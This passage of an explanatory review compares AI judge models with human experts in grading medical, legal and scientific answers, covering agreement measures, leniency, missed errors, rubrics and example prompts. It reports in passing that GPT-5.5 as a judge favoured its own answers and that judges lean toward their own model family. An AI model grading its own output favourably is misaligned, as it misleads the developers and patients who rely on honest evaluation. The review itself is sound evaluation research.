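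This fits poorly with the usual argument that choosing is easier than scoring. Choosing may be easier for people, who can read both texts without favouring the first. Discharge summaries are also long, and two competent ones may differ in ways that matter little, so a pairwise test on them is harder than one that compares a good answer with a dangerous one.

The error-detection results show that even a chance-corrected coefficient is not enough for choosing a judge. With detailed rules in its prompt, Qwen3-235B caught 90% of the harmful errors, more than any other judge, but had the lowest agreement coefficient, 0.52. MedGemma, with the same kind of prompt, caught only 13% of the errors yet agreed more closely with the experts. Most passages contained no error, so a judge that rarely flagged one was usually right. A hospital that chose its judge by the coefficient would have avoided Qwen3-235B's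 false alarms, but it would also have rejected the judge that found the most errors.

On the two scoring tasks, agreement varied more between criteria than between judges. For every judge, agreement with experts was above 0.9 on whether a nursing summary was comprehensible, organized and succinct, but at most 0.71 on whether it was accurate or cited its sources properly, which probably matter more to a patient.

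Where studies measured experts in the same way as the judge, the results compare as follows:

| Task | Measure | Judge | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact present in a summary (*MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, first system) | Kappa | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Accuracy of answers about eyes (*Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*) | Kappa | 0.75–0.79 | 0.66 |
| Completeness of the same answers | Kappa | 0.44–0.47 | 0.57 |
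| Eleven criteria, Rwanda (Williams and colleagues) | Weighted kappa | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| More complete of two discharge summaries (Pakull and colleagues) | Gwet's coefficient | −0.06–0.39 | 0.51 |

### Too strict or too lenient

Judges are often stricter or more lenient than experts, and it is hard to predict which. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a panel of Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude Opus 4.1 agreed fairly well with expert panels on 300 scores but was consistently stricter. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most lenient judge in Rwanda, but it was probably strict here, because the three models agreed closely with one another. If so, a model's leniency depends on the task, the rubric and the experts, and a developer can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount.

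The choice of expert can matter just as much. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), two clinicians and the author labelled 50 replies according to whether the AI had shown appropriate uncertainty when it lacked information. Agreement among the three was respectable, with a kappa of 0.64 (95% interval 0.47 to 0.79). All four judges passed more replies than the stricter clinician did. The sample is small and that clinician may have been too strict, but a developer worried about overconfident medical advice would want to know about the difference.

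### Law and science

The legal results described earlier are mixed. A panel of three models agreed well with the experts on Swiss law exams, while the best judge of passages from human-rights decisions reached a kappa of only 0.40 with a single lawyer.

*AppellateGen*, a benchmark for drafting appeal judgments, reports a kappa of 0.452 between the judge and experts on one task and higher rank correlations on others. Rank correlation ignores consistent harshness or leniency, so the higher values do not show that the judge agreed more closely with experts on those other tasks.

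*PaperBench*, which OpenAI released in 2025, was an early test in science. AI agents tried to reproduce machine-learning papers, and a judge graded their attempts against rubrics that OpenAI had developed with the papers' authors. A judge built on o3-mini reached an F1 of 0.83 against human graders. The model is now long out of date, but the approach resembles that of the more successful medical projects. It is hard to judge consistently whether an agent has reproduced a paper, and the rubrics replaced that single judgment with many small requirements that an attempt either met or did not.

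### Would newer models do better?

Much of the published evidence concerns old models. In the review of 134 studies, the two most common judges were GPT-4o (34 studies) and the smaller GPT-4o-mini (17). Current models are probably better at detecting a wrong dose or applying a complicated rubric.

But newer models did not always agree more with experts in these studies. GPT-4o had the highest kappa in that review, 0.88, for judging the quality of medical images. The much newer GPT-5.2 had the lowest agreement rate, 0.66, for deciding whether a link between biomedical terms was correct, too broad, too narrow or wrong altogether. GPT-4o's correlation with experts was only 0.48 on the safety of counselling responses. Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 when it checked medical concepts, and 0.24 after researchers had altered them.

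Extra reasoning does not reliably help either. In Pakull and colleagues' test, the version of Qwen3-235B that reasons at length before answering caught 62% of harmful errors with the detailed prompt, while the version that does not caught 90%. But the reasoning version raised fewer false alarms, so neither was better on both measures.

More recently, Feng and colleagues gave GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 the same pairs of answers that their physicians had compared. The judges received no examples or training, and the four AI systems were ranked by the wins and losses each judge gave them. The judges generally agreed with the physicians on which system was best. Across the full ranking, Kendall's τ with the physicians averaged 0.47 for Gemini, 0.27 for Claude and −0.20 for GPT-5.5, which favoured its own answers even though the physicians had ranked them last. A panel of the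 three scored −0.07.

These figures exaggerate the disagreement somewhat. Four systems make only six pairs, so swapping two neighbours in an otherwise perfect ranking lowers τ from 1 to 0.67. On accuracy, the physicians' net wins for Claude and Gemini differed by less than one percentage point, so a judge could lose a third of a point for swapping two systems that the physicians barely distinguished. GPT-5.5's negative score is harder to explain this way. Leaving ties aside, a judge that puts the physicians' favourite first cannot score below 0, however it orders the other three. GPT-5.5 must therefore have put another system first on at least one of the five dimensions. The physicians' favourite was OpenEvidence's own tool, and OpenEvidence also sent out the surveys, so an independent replication would be useful.

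None of these medical studies tested successive generations of a model against the same expert labels, so there is no good estimate of how much of the shortfall newer models would remove. Newer models are likely to help most where a judge lacks knowledge or loses track of a long text, and less where experts apply an unwritten standard, because even a more capable model would have to guess it.

For now, the task predicts how closely a judge agrees with experts better than the model's release date does. Agreement tends to be high when the judge makes one small decision at a time, the evidence is in the text it is given, and experts agree with each other. Developers can often bring a task closer to these conditions by breaking a broad criterion such as "complete" into the specific points an answer must contain, but an expert has to specify those points.

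## What do judges miss that experts notice?

Kappa and correlation measure how much a judge and an expert disagree, but two judges with the same kappa can make very different mistakes. Researchers who reviewed individual disagreements found that some kinds of mistake recur.

### Errors outside the expected answer

*Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (Lasik, Pokrywka et al., 2026) removed the options from multiple-choice exam questions and had language models answer in their own words. A judge model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and six medical experts then marked the answers right or wrong. The judge and the experts could see the official answer but had to accept other correct answers too.

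After the team discarded unclear questions and the marks of one expert who disagreed with the rest, 743 answers remained. Kappa was 0.649 between the judge and the experts and 0.92 among the experts, though the experts had only 15 answers in common. The experts passed 220 of the 743 answers and the judge passed 270. Together with the kappa between judge and experts, these totals imply that the judge passed about 83 answers that the experts failed and failed about 33 that the experts passed.

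To find out why experts and judges disagreed, a senior physician reviewed 74 answers on which one expert had contradicted the unanimous verdict of seven other judges, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Three were set aside because the official answers were out of date. In 14 of the remaining 71, the answer contained the expected information but added something wrong, as if it had named the right drug but given the wrong dose. The experts failed all 14, and every judge passed them. Fourteen answers, including some of the same ones, used medical terms that don't exist, such as hybrids of Polish and Latin, and the experts failed 12 of them.

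The judges also rejected answers that the experts accepted. Three questions had originally asked candidates to pick the false statement from a list. The list had been removed, so the models made up their own false statements, which is a reasonable response to the question as worded. In 20 cases, an answer fitted a valid reading of the question but not the official answer, and the experts accepted 19 of them. This evidence is weaker because 13 of the 20 cases came from the expert whose marks the team had discarded. The other two patterns remain when that expert is excluded.

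The judges would make both kinds of mistake if they mainly checked for overlap with the official answer. A panel would not have helped, since all seven judges agreed in every one of these cases. Lasik and colleagues suggest more explicit instructions, which seems worth trying. A judge may do better if instructed to fail any answer that contains a serious error.

### Legal writing that only looks right

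Candidates for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts, sit an exam in which they write a judgment on a set of facts. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) entered three models in the 2025 exam, and the official committee marked their work. GPT-4o then marked the same three judgments, given the official criteria and a correct legal analysis.

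| Judgment written by | Total from committee (of 100) | Total from GPT-4o (of 100) | Legal provisions, committee (of 30) | Legal provisions, GPT-4o (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

The pass mark was 50, so the committee failed all three models, while GPT-4o would have passed them comfortably. According to the committee, Claude cited articles that do not exist, GPT-4.1 ruled on a problem the case did not contain, and Bielik dated its judgment earlier than the appeal it was deciding. GPT-4o and the committee agreed much more closely on style and language, where both gave GPT-4.1 and Claude 7 or 8 points out of 10.

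The committee members admitted that the texts had looked valid to them too at first glance. They changed their minds when they read the reasoning closely, which GPT-4o apparently did not do, even with the correct analysis available.

Three texts and one judge from 2024 aren't enough to show how far off a current judge would be. But the judge gave all three failed attempts 28 out of 30 for legal provisions, so it can't have been distinguishing good citations from bad ones. The panel that did well on Swiss law exams took the lowest of three models' scores, which gives some protection against inflated scores like these.

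### Judges rarely abstain

An expert who does not know enough to mark an answer can decline to mark it. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges also decline when they do not know enough. They took 3,800 questions from flashcards that German medical students use, each with one blank to fill in, and had five models answer each one. Ten physicians and nine judges marked the answers correct or incorrect, or abstained if they lacked the expertise to be confident. The guidelines required precise answers, so "O negative" was correct for the universal donor blood group, for example, but "O" alone was not.

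All ten physicians marked the answers to 200 of the questions. A physician's kappa with the majority of the other nine averaged 0.709, and Gemini 3 Flash's kappa with the majority of all ten was 0.694. The model's 95% interval is 0.62 to 0.75, so it could be noticeably worse than the average physician, but the result is good.

The physicians' median abstention rate rose from 2.7% on the questions they rated easiest to 13.7% on the hardest. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, the two judges that agreed best with the physicians, marked all 19,000 answers without abstaining. Five other judges abstained on about 0.5% of answers or fewer. The remaining two, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3-4B, abstained on 6.4% and 4.2%, but they agreed least with the physicians. Qwen3-4B also abstained more on the easiest questions than on the hardest.

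The kappas do not reflect any of this, because Philipp and colleagues excluded abstentions from the calculation. A judge that guesses when it should abstain is therefore penalized only if the guess is wrong.

It is less clear that the judges should have abstained as often as the physicians. Eight of the ten physicians worked in neurology departments, so many of the flashcards fell outside their specialty, and a model with broader knowledge may have less reason to abstain. The physicians' abstention rates also varied widely, from 7% to 41% among the middle half of them on the hardest questions. It matters more whether a judge would abstain on the answers it is likely to get wrong, which Philipp and colleagues say their data can't settle.

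A hospital might have the judge mark every answer and send a physician only those on which it abstains. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, the physician would receive no answers, even though about 12% of the model's verdicts on the shared questions contradicted the physicians' majority.

### Lay taste and expert taste

In 2024, Szymanski and colleagues tested whether judges' preferences match those of experts or lay readers. They wrote 25 questions about diet and 25 about mental health, and had GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo answer each one. Ten dietitians, ten clinical psychologists, ten lay readers for each field and a GPT-4 judge then picked the better answer. The judge chose twice, once with an ordinary prompt and once with a prompt to act as an expert in the field.

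| Who agreed | Diet | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with one another | 75% | 72% |
| Judge with experts | 64% | 60% |
| Judge acting as an expert, with experts | 68% | 64% |
| Judge with lay readers | 80% | 80% |
| Judge acting as an expert, with lay readers | 76% | 76% |

The written explanations help account for the gap. GPT-4 tended to treat longer, more detailed answers as clearer. The experts often preferred shorter answers, and the psychologists worried that too much information could overwhelm or alarm a client. One psychologist called an answer "harmful, bad" because it used a couple of vague symptoms to tell the reader what condition they probably had. In its explanations, GPT-4 mostly repeated details from the answers and did not flag this kind of harm.

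Szymanski and colleagues suggest that models share lay people's tastes because developers train them largely on lay people's preferences. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it. The judge would also agree more with lay readers than with experts if lay readers agreed more with one another than experts do.

The often-quoted figures of 68% and 64% are the results with the expert role. The improvement from the role was tiny. The judge's percentages are all multiples of four, so they are probably shares of the 25 questions, which would make a four-point gain a single question. On narrower questions, the role sometimes made the results worse. The judge's agreement with psychologists about which answer was clearer fell from 70% to 40%, though on only about ten questions.

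Later work does not show that telling a judge to act as an expert helps. Philipp and colleagues gave all nine of their judges the role of medical expert, so they could not measure its effect. Kappa still ranged from 0.33 to 0.69, so any benefit from the role did not make up for a weak model. Adding the role takes almost no effort, but a developer should test it against expert labels before keeping it.

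Judges newer than GPT-4 still prefer a certain style. Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues (2026), cited in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), found that clinical judges may favour AI-written answers over human-written ones, partly because of their length and style. *aipsy-judge* (2026) reports that none of three frontier models was reliable enough to grade the safety of mental health conversations. But judges don't always miss expert taste. In the ophthalmology study described earlier, a judge agreed with a senior specialist on empathy more closely than a resident did.

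### Catching a judge that approves everything

An overall agreement rate can hide errors that all go in one direction. Ren (2026), in *MAM-AI*, needed a judge for a system that answers medical questions from nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, and compared five candidates on 6,853 HealthBench verdicts from physicians. Ren then split the results by the physicians' verdict. The table covers the criteria on which physicians agreed with one another:

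| Judge | Overall agreement | Agreement where physicians said "met" | Agreement where physicians said "not met" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "met" | 85% | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 89% | 96% | 45% |
| Nemotron-253B | 87% | 93% | 55% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 82% | 84% | 68% |
| GPT-5 mini | 79% | 81% | 70% |
| GPT-5 | 72% | 70% | 82% |

Three of the five real judges have a lower overall agreement rate than a rule that marks every criterion "met". In the warfarin example from the start, that rule would give both the dangerous reply about ibuprofen and the safe reply 11 points out of 20, because it would award each all 20 positive points and then apply the nine-point penalty.

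The order of the judges reverses in the last column. Llama 4 Maverick agreed with physicians most often overall but passed more than half of the criteria that the physicians had marked "not met". GPT-5 had the lowest overall agreement and passed only 18% of those criteria. As in Pakull and colleagues' test, a team choosing by overall agreement would not have picked the judge that caught the most failures.

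Ren chose gpt-oss-120b because its rate of "met" verdicts was close to the physicians', and because anyone can download it and repeat the scoring. The case for choosing it over GPT-5 is less clear if both kinds of error matter equally, since the average of the last two columns is 76% for both models. GPT-5 wrongly fails more criteria, while gpt-oss-120b wrongly passes more. For safety criteria, false alarms would usually be preferable to wrong passes, as long as someone has time to check them.

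Sometimes "not met" is the more common verdict. This was true in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), so a judge that rejected everything would have looked good. The paper therefore used macro-F1 as its main measure. The two separate agreement rates are even more informative, because macro-F1 does not show which way the errors go.

### Are judges too lenient?

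Earlier clinical studies have found that AI scorers give higher marks than people do, according to *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making* (Baek, Hur and Kim, 2026). The Polish results fit this pattern, and so does *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025), in which judges inflated scores compared with human ratings of 1,000 conversations.

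But this has too many exceptions to be a rule. GPT-5 marked nearly 19 percentage points fewer HealthBench criteria as met than physicians did. GPT-5.1 was also stricter than physicians in *ClinConsensus*, as were all nine judges that Hisada and colleagues tried in Japan. Those nine judges' shift toward stricter scores was smaller than the average gap of 0.235 between two physicians' scores for the same case. But a constant shift remains when scores are averaged over many cases, while differences between physicians partly cancel.

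The same judge can also be generous on one set of cases and harsh on another. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) compares GPT-5, Gemini and Claude as judges on several sets of medical cases. GPT-5 was the most generous of the three on difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, giving an average score of 80%. On another set of diagnostic cases, it gave an average of 59%, 15 points below the physicians' average. Gemini matched the physicians' average on that second set but fell below it on the first.

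What a judge notices depends partly on how specific its criteria are. Baek and colleagues had four open models score treatment recommendations for 16 invented patients with type 2 diabetes, producing more than 580,000 scores. Average scores on the seven treatment questions were between 74 and 78 out of 100 without a rubric and between 27 and 66 with a rubric written for the particular patient, a drop of 8 to 50 points depending on the question. The choice of judge model changed scores by up to 13 points, while telling the judge to be strict instead of lenient lowered them by only about 2.

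The rubric also helped judges distinguish recommendations by models that had reference documents from those by models that didn't. The gap between the two groups' scores was 1.8 to 5.1 times as large with the rubric. But the experiment had no physicians' scores for comparison, so it shows what affects a judge's scores, not which scores were right. The rubric's effect is also hard to isolate, because judges without it gave a single number, while judges with it scored each element separately.

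This fits the pattern in the other studies fairly well. GPT-4o was far too generous when scoring broad qualities such as the use of legal provisions, while the judges in Japan were too strict when checking specific criteria one at a time. One plausible reason is that a judge with a specific criterion looks for its exact content and rejects an answer that only implies it, while a physician would give that answer credit. The choice of model still matters, since two of the judges in Ren's results were more lenient than physicians on specific criteria.

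The quality of the answers matters too, and this is easy to overlook. Let p be the share of answers that experts pass. Let a be the share of the experts' fails that the judge passes, and b the share of the experts' passes that it fails. The judge's pass rate is then higher than the experts' by

(1 − p) × a − p × b

In the Polish medical study, experts passed 30% of the answers. The totals imply that the judge passed about 16% of the answers experts failed and failed about 15% of those they passed. Although these error rates were almost equal, the judge looked lenient, with a pass rate about 7 percentage points above the experts', mainly because most of the answers were wrong and gave it more chances to pass something it should have failed. If experts had passed 70% of the answers, the same error rates would have made the judge look about 6 points too strict.

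Judges that rarely use the ends of a scale cause a similar effect. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites several studies, mostly outside medicine, in which judges' scores clustered near the middle. Such a judge scores terrible answers too high and excellent ones too low, so a developer who measures its bias on an early, weak version of a system could find that the bias reverses once the system improves.

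Whether a judge looks strict or lenient also depends on which experts it is compared with. In *Between Help and Harm* (2025), a study of AI replies to people in a mental health crisis, one expert rated 33.2% of replies higher than the other did and 6.8% lower. A judge halfway between the two would look strict compared with one and lenient compared with the other. Judges also tend to be more lenient toward answers from their own model family, so the same judge can be too lenient on one system and too strict on another within a single test.

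### Dangerous errors that an average hides

A judge whose pass rate matches the experts' can still be unsafe. Ren describes gpt-oss-120b as mildly conservative because it marked 3.8 percentage points fewer criteria as met than physicians did. But it also passed 32% of the criteria that physicians agreed were not met. It wrongly failed more criteria than it wrongly passed, and the two kinds of error partly cancelled out in the overall pass rate.

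Combining criteria has the same effect. If a judge is accurate on tone, structure and completeness but misses drug interactions, its average over the four will still be fairly high. Bokov and colleagues therefore recommend checking a judge against physicians on each criterion separately, and *aipsy-judge* reports that the failures on psychological safety showed up only when the criteria were checked this way.

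Reporting dangerous errors separately is of little use if the test set contains too few of them. If one answer in 100 contains a dangerous error, a random sample of 1,000 expert labels will include about ten. Even if a judge catches all ten, the result is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a judge that misses a quarter of such errors. Few projects can pay specialists for 1,000 labels. It is cheaper to collect answers with known dangerous errors, have experts confirm them, and separately report how many the judge catches.

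## Can expert judgement be written into a rubric or a prompt?

Experts can write down much, but not all, of what they look for, and a judge model usually agrees with them more when it is given these criteria. Of the ways to use expert labels, this also takes the fewest resources, because the developer changes only the text the judge reads, not the model. Developers have tried it with as few as 20 labelled answers. An expert can also read the resulting rubric or prompt and object to it.

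### What a human rubric adds

Experts can write the rubric themselves, as physicians did for HealthBench. Since this takes a lot of their time, it matters how much better their rubrics are than the ones a model writes for itself.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, measured the difference on 1,147 pairs of answers to questions about coding, science, safety and everyday topics. People had already marked one answer in each pair as better. Two annotators independently wrote a rubric for each question without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged the two versions. Most rubrics had four to six yes-or-no checks. Seven judges then picked the better answer under three conditions:

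| Judge | No rubric | Rubric the judge wrote | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

On average, the judges gained about 6 percentage points from their own rubrics and another 26 from the human ones. The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary pairs, because Zhang and colleagues deliberately kept difficult ones, such as pairs in which the worse answer was longer or better formatted, or on which judge models had reasoned badly. This selection also explains why two judges did worse than chance without a rubric.

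More computation did not close the gap. When GPT-4o-mini sampled 32 rubrics per question instead of four, its accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8%, while Gemini-3-Flash stayed at about 57%. Having the models revise their rubrics changed accuracy by at most one percentage point. But just two criteria drawn at random from the human rubric raised Gemini-3-Flash's accuracy to 75.4%, and eight raised it to 85.3%.

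Extra samples don't help if they all leave out the same thing. One user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The human rubric required an answer to point out the missing rate and ask for it. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic, so the judge preferred an answer that assumed 3%. In medicine, the same mistake could reward an answer that confidently recommends a dose when the question doesn't mention the patient's kidney function.

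Zhang and colleagues compared the criteria from five rubric-writing methods with criteria written by people. The methods recovered 26% to 54% of the human criteria, and 54% to 76% of the criteria they produced matched no human criterion. The paper calls these unmatched criteria hallucinations, which is too harsh, since a criterion can be sensible even if it isn't on people's list of five. The method that recovered the most started from broad criteria written by people, so even a short outline from an expert may be worth having.

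### From comments to criteria

Many experts who have no time to write a rubric have already commented on drafts. Rubric distillation turns such comments into criteria that a judge can reuse. Suppose a pharmacist leaves three comments on a chatbot's replies:

| Passage in the reply | Pharmacist's comment |
|---|---|
| "Ibuprofen is fine for a few days" (the patient takes warfarin) | "No. Bleeding risk with warfarin." |
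| "Aspirin should help your headache" (the patient takes apixaban, another blood thinner) | "Same problem as the ibuprofen." |
| "Contact your doctor if you notice any bleeding" | "Black stools or a blow to the head can't wait. Send them to emergency care." |

The comments on ibuprofen and aspirin share a reason, so they become one criterion: "If the patient takes a blood thinner, the reply warns against ibuprofen, aspirin and similar painkillers." The comment on bleeding becomes another: "If the reply mentions bleeding, it names the signs that need emergency care."

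The developer can now test these criteria on a reply that the pharmacist has commented on. The reply tells a patient on apixaban not to stop the low-dose aspirin that her cardiologist prescribed. Using the rubric, a model predicts that the pharmacist will object to the aspirin, but the pharmacist wrote "Good, she should ask cardiology first." The developer adds an exception for aspirin prescribed by a doctor who knows about the blood thinner.

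*Feedback-to-Rubrics* (Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues, 2026) automated this process. A language model infers a first rubric from the experts' comments. Each criterion states when it applies, what concern to raise and how it differs from similar criteria, and includes example comments. The model then receives a draft, a highlighted passage and the rubric, predicts the expert's comment, and cites the criteria it used. A judge scores how well the prediction matches the expert's comment, from 0 to 10, and explains the score. Finally, a model uses the scores, explanations and cited criteria to revise the rubric. It can add a missing criterion, split a broad one or merge two that overlap. The team ran ten rounds and kept the rubric that did best on validation data, which are labelled items used only to choose between versions.

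The revisions can add something the first rubric missed. One reviewer of student research proposals doubted that a student could recruit 50 healthcare professionals and 50 educators for a bachelor's thesis. This doubt appeared in the first rubric as a request for more detail about the method, while the final rubric also covered whether the plan was feasible.

Yoshida and colleagues tested the rubrics on comments that had played no part in building or choosing them:

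| Match between predicted and actual comments (0–10) | No rubric | First rubric | Revised rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research proposals, human comments | 3.00 | 3.21 | 3.42 |
| Language learners' essays, human comments | 7.98 | 8.54 | 8.71 |
| Seven tasks with machine-written comments, average | 2.16 | 4.31 | 4.60 |
| All nine tasks, average | 2.90 | 4.66 | 4.93 |

Most of the improvement came from having a rubric at all, and the ten rounds of revision added only 0.27 points on average. The rubrics also did better than showing the model the three most similar past comments, a method that scored 3.97.

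The average gain overstates what to expect with comments from experts. For seven of the nine tasks, a model had written the comments by following an existing rubric, so there was a short set of rules to recover. Human comments may not follow such rules, and the gains on them were much smaller. The proposal result is especially uncertain because the test contained only 43 comments on three proposals, and scores varied between runs by about as much as the rubric improved them.

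The experiment also didn't test whether the model could find problems itself, as a judge must, because it was shown which passages the expert had commented on. Even a model that predicts an expert's comments correctly may not reach the expert's verdict, because a comment may not reveal how serious the problem is. A developer who distils a rubric this way still has to test the judge's scores against expert labels.

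### Reusing old rubrics

An organization that has been evaluating AI systems for some time may have hundreds of rubrics, each written for a different question. *From Cases to Criteria* (Deng, Huang and Zhao, 2026) proposes RubricDuo, a method for reusing them. Similar questions can have different requirements, so the rubric from the most similar old question is not always the best one to adapt. Suppose a traveller wants a two-night hotel stay for no more than $300 in total, including taxes and fees. An old hotel rubric might check only the nightly rate, while a rubric for a restaurant booking might check that the total includes the service charge. The restaurant criterion is more useful here, even though its topic is less similar.

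RubricDuo therefore indexes old criteria by what they require. A model extracts the requirement behind each criterion and groups similar requirements under headings such as "budget compliance". For a new question, the model selects the relevant headings, retrieves similar old questions with their rubrics, and drafts a new rubric. It then uses old criteria under the same headings to make each drafted criterion more precise.

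Deng and colleagues tested this with 917 old rubrics from RubricBench and 1,000 from HealthBench. The table gives the share of new answer pairs for which a judge preferred the better answer:

| Source of the rubric | RubricBench (230 pairs) | HealthBench (255 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Model, from the question alone | 47.1% | 40.0% |
| Model, using RubricDuo | 53.3% | 52.0% |
| People | 75.1% | 56.1% |

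RubricDuo closed about a fifth of the gap between the model's rubrics and the human ones on RubricBench. It closed three-quarters of the gap on HealthBench, but even the physicians' rubrics for that benchmark scored the better answer higher only 56% of the time, partly because ties counted as misses. Old rubrics from the same field also helped more than general ones. RubricDuo reached 47.9% accuracy on the medical questions when it could draw only on RubricBench's general rubrics.

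Most of the gain on RubricBench disappeared with a stronger rubric writer. Qwen3.8-flash, the newest of three models tested, reached 54.9% accuracy when it wrote rubrics from the question alone and 55.9% with RubricDuo, a difference no larger than the variation between runs. The elaborate index also added little. With the original model, a simpler search through old rubrics and criteria, followed by the same drafting and refining, reached 53.0%, compared with 53.3% for the full method.

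These results also update RubricBench's findings. With the same judge, rubrics written from the question alone scored 45.5% when Qwen3.5-flash wrote them and 54.9% when Qwen3.8-flash did. Newer models therefore seem to write better rubrics, but theirs still scored 20 points below rubrics written by people.

### Splitting a legal answer into points

A single rubric may not suit legal questions about contracts, since what an answer should contain depends on the contract. In *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025) instead tried to write down how lawyers review an answer. The four lawyers they interviewed described checking each assertion against the contract, deciding whether it was relevant and looking for omissions.

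LeMAJ has a judge do the same. The judge splits the answer into self-contained points and labels each one correct, incorrect or irrelevant. It then adds any important points that are missing. These counts give four scores:

- Correctness = correct / (correct + incorrect)
- Precision = correct / (correct + irrelevant)
- Recall = correct / (correct + missing)
- Relevance = F1, calculated from this precision and recall

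One example question was about a contract's payment terms. The judge found two correct points in the answer and one irrelevant point about order forms. It also found that the answer omitted the supplier's right to suspend its services if the customer pays late. Correctness was therefore 1, while precision, recall and relevance were all 2/3. A lawyer who disagrees with a score can see which point to dispute.

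Enguehard and colleagues compared the scores with lawyers' ratings of the same answers. They used the company's own contracts and a selection from LegalBench, a public set of legal tasks. The comparison included ready-made judges from DeepEval, a software package for evaluating language models, running on the same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

| Correlation with lawyers | Company contracts | LegalBench contracts |
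|---|---|---|
| Correctness, LeMAJ | 0.26 | 0.70 |
| Correctness, best DeepEval judge | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Relevance, LeMAJ | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Relevance, best DeepEval judge | 0.05 | 0.08 |

LeMAJ was clearly better than these alternatives, but only the 0.70 is high. That figure may be partly due to 20 answers that the team deliberately made wrong or partly wrong, since such errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. Splitting answers into parts can't fully explain the improvement, because one of DeepEval's measures also assesses an answer part by part.

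Splitting answers into points also affected how well the lawyers agreed with one another. Two lawyers rated 150 LegalBench answers on a five-point scale, and lawyers also labelled the points that LeMAJ had extracted from the same answers. Agreement on correctness rose from 0.77 for the ratings to 0.88 for the labels, but agreement on relevance barely changed, from 0.53 to 0.54. Lawyers looking at the same assertion can check it against the contract, but they may still disagree about what the client needed to know.

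Several members of the LeMAJ team worked at Robin AI, a legal software company. The team suggests using LeMAJ to decide which answers lawyers need to review. They estimate that skipping answers with high scores would save up to 50% of review time on the company's contracts and up to 30% on LegalBench. However, the correlation between LeMAJ's correctness score and lawyers' ratings was only 0.26 on the company's contracts. Before relying on LeMAJ to skip reviews, a firm should have lawyers read a random sample of the answers it would skip.

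### Applying the rubric

A judge may not follow even a good rubric. In RubricBench, judges given human rubrics still chose the wrong answer about 15% of the time or more. Zhang and colleagues found cases in which a judge wrote that an answer had failed an essential requirement, then chose it anyway because its explanation was better. In another case, a judge counted how many criteria each answer met, although one of the unmet criteria was essential. When both answers met every criterion, a judge sometimes added another one to break the tie.

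Developers can prevent some of these errors by having the judge return only a verdict on each criterion and using ordinary software to combine the verdicts. If a reply recommends a dangerous drug combination, for example, the software can fail it regardless of the other verdicts. The expert then has to say which criteria are essential, and many rubrics leave this unclear.

*LLMs as Judges for Domain-Specific Text* tested different ways of combining scores on sentences that a model had written from sensor readings for daily drilling reports. The judges gave either a single score, a weighted score across several criteria, or separate scores that were combined outside the judge. Larger judges were more consistent, but reliability still varied greatly with the prompt and the method of combining scores. Smaller judges missed errors in numbers and technical terms even with structured criteria.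 The paper recommends putting domain knowledge into the rubric, but its results suggest that this won't make a judge reliable if it is too small to apply that knowledge.

### Examples in the prompt

Some standards are easier to show with examples than to describe. Few-shot prompting adds a handful of labelled cases to the judge's prompt, such as an answer that experts rated "partially complete", so the judge can imitate the experts' ratings.

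*Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden, 2026) uses this method for a judge of ChatInvent, an AstraZeneca assistant that designs molecules and plans how to make them. Five researchers in AI for chemistry scored its answers to 30 questions for completeness, relevance, clarity of structure and adherence to the assistant's intended role. The team drew eight examples for the prompt from 20 of the questions and tested the judge on the other ten.

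Mean alignment with the experts rose from 0.80 to 0.86, where an exact match counts as 1, a score one step away as 0.5, and a score two steps away as 0. The test had 40 scores, four for each of ten questions, so the improvement is equivalent to the judge moving one step closer to the experts on five scores. That is encouraging, but ten different questions could easily have given a different result.

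The choice of questions may have mattered more than the examples. When the team took the majority of three runs on all 30 questions, the judge without examples had differed from the experts' majority on 16 of 120 scores, each time by one step. The same formula gives an alignment of 0.93 for those scores. Either the ten test questions must have been unusually hard, or the team must have calculated the 0.80 differently.

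The measure also makes it easy for a judge to score well. The experts' majority never gave the lowest score for relevance or clarity, so a judge that always gave full marks on those two criteria would lose at most half a point per rating. A developer should also check whether examples help the judge recognize bad answers. This requires some bad answers in both the prompt and the test.

### Letting a model rewrite the prompt

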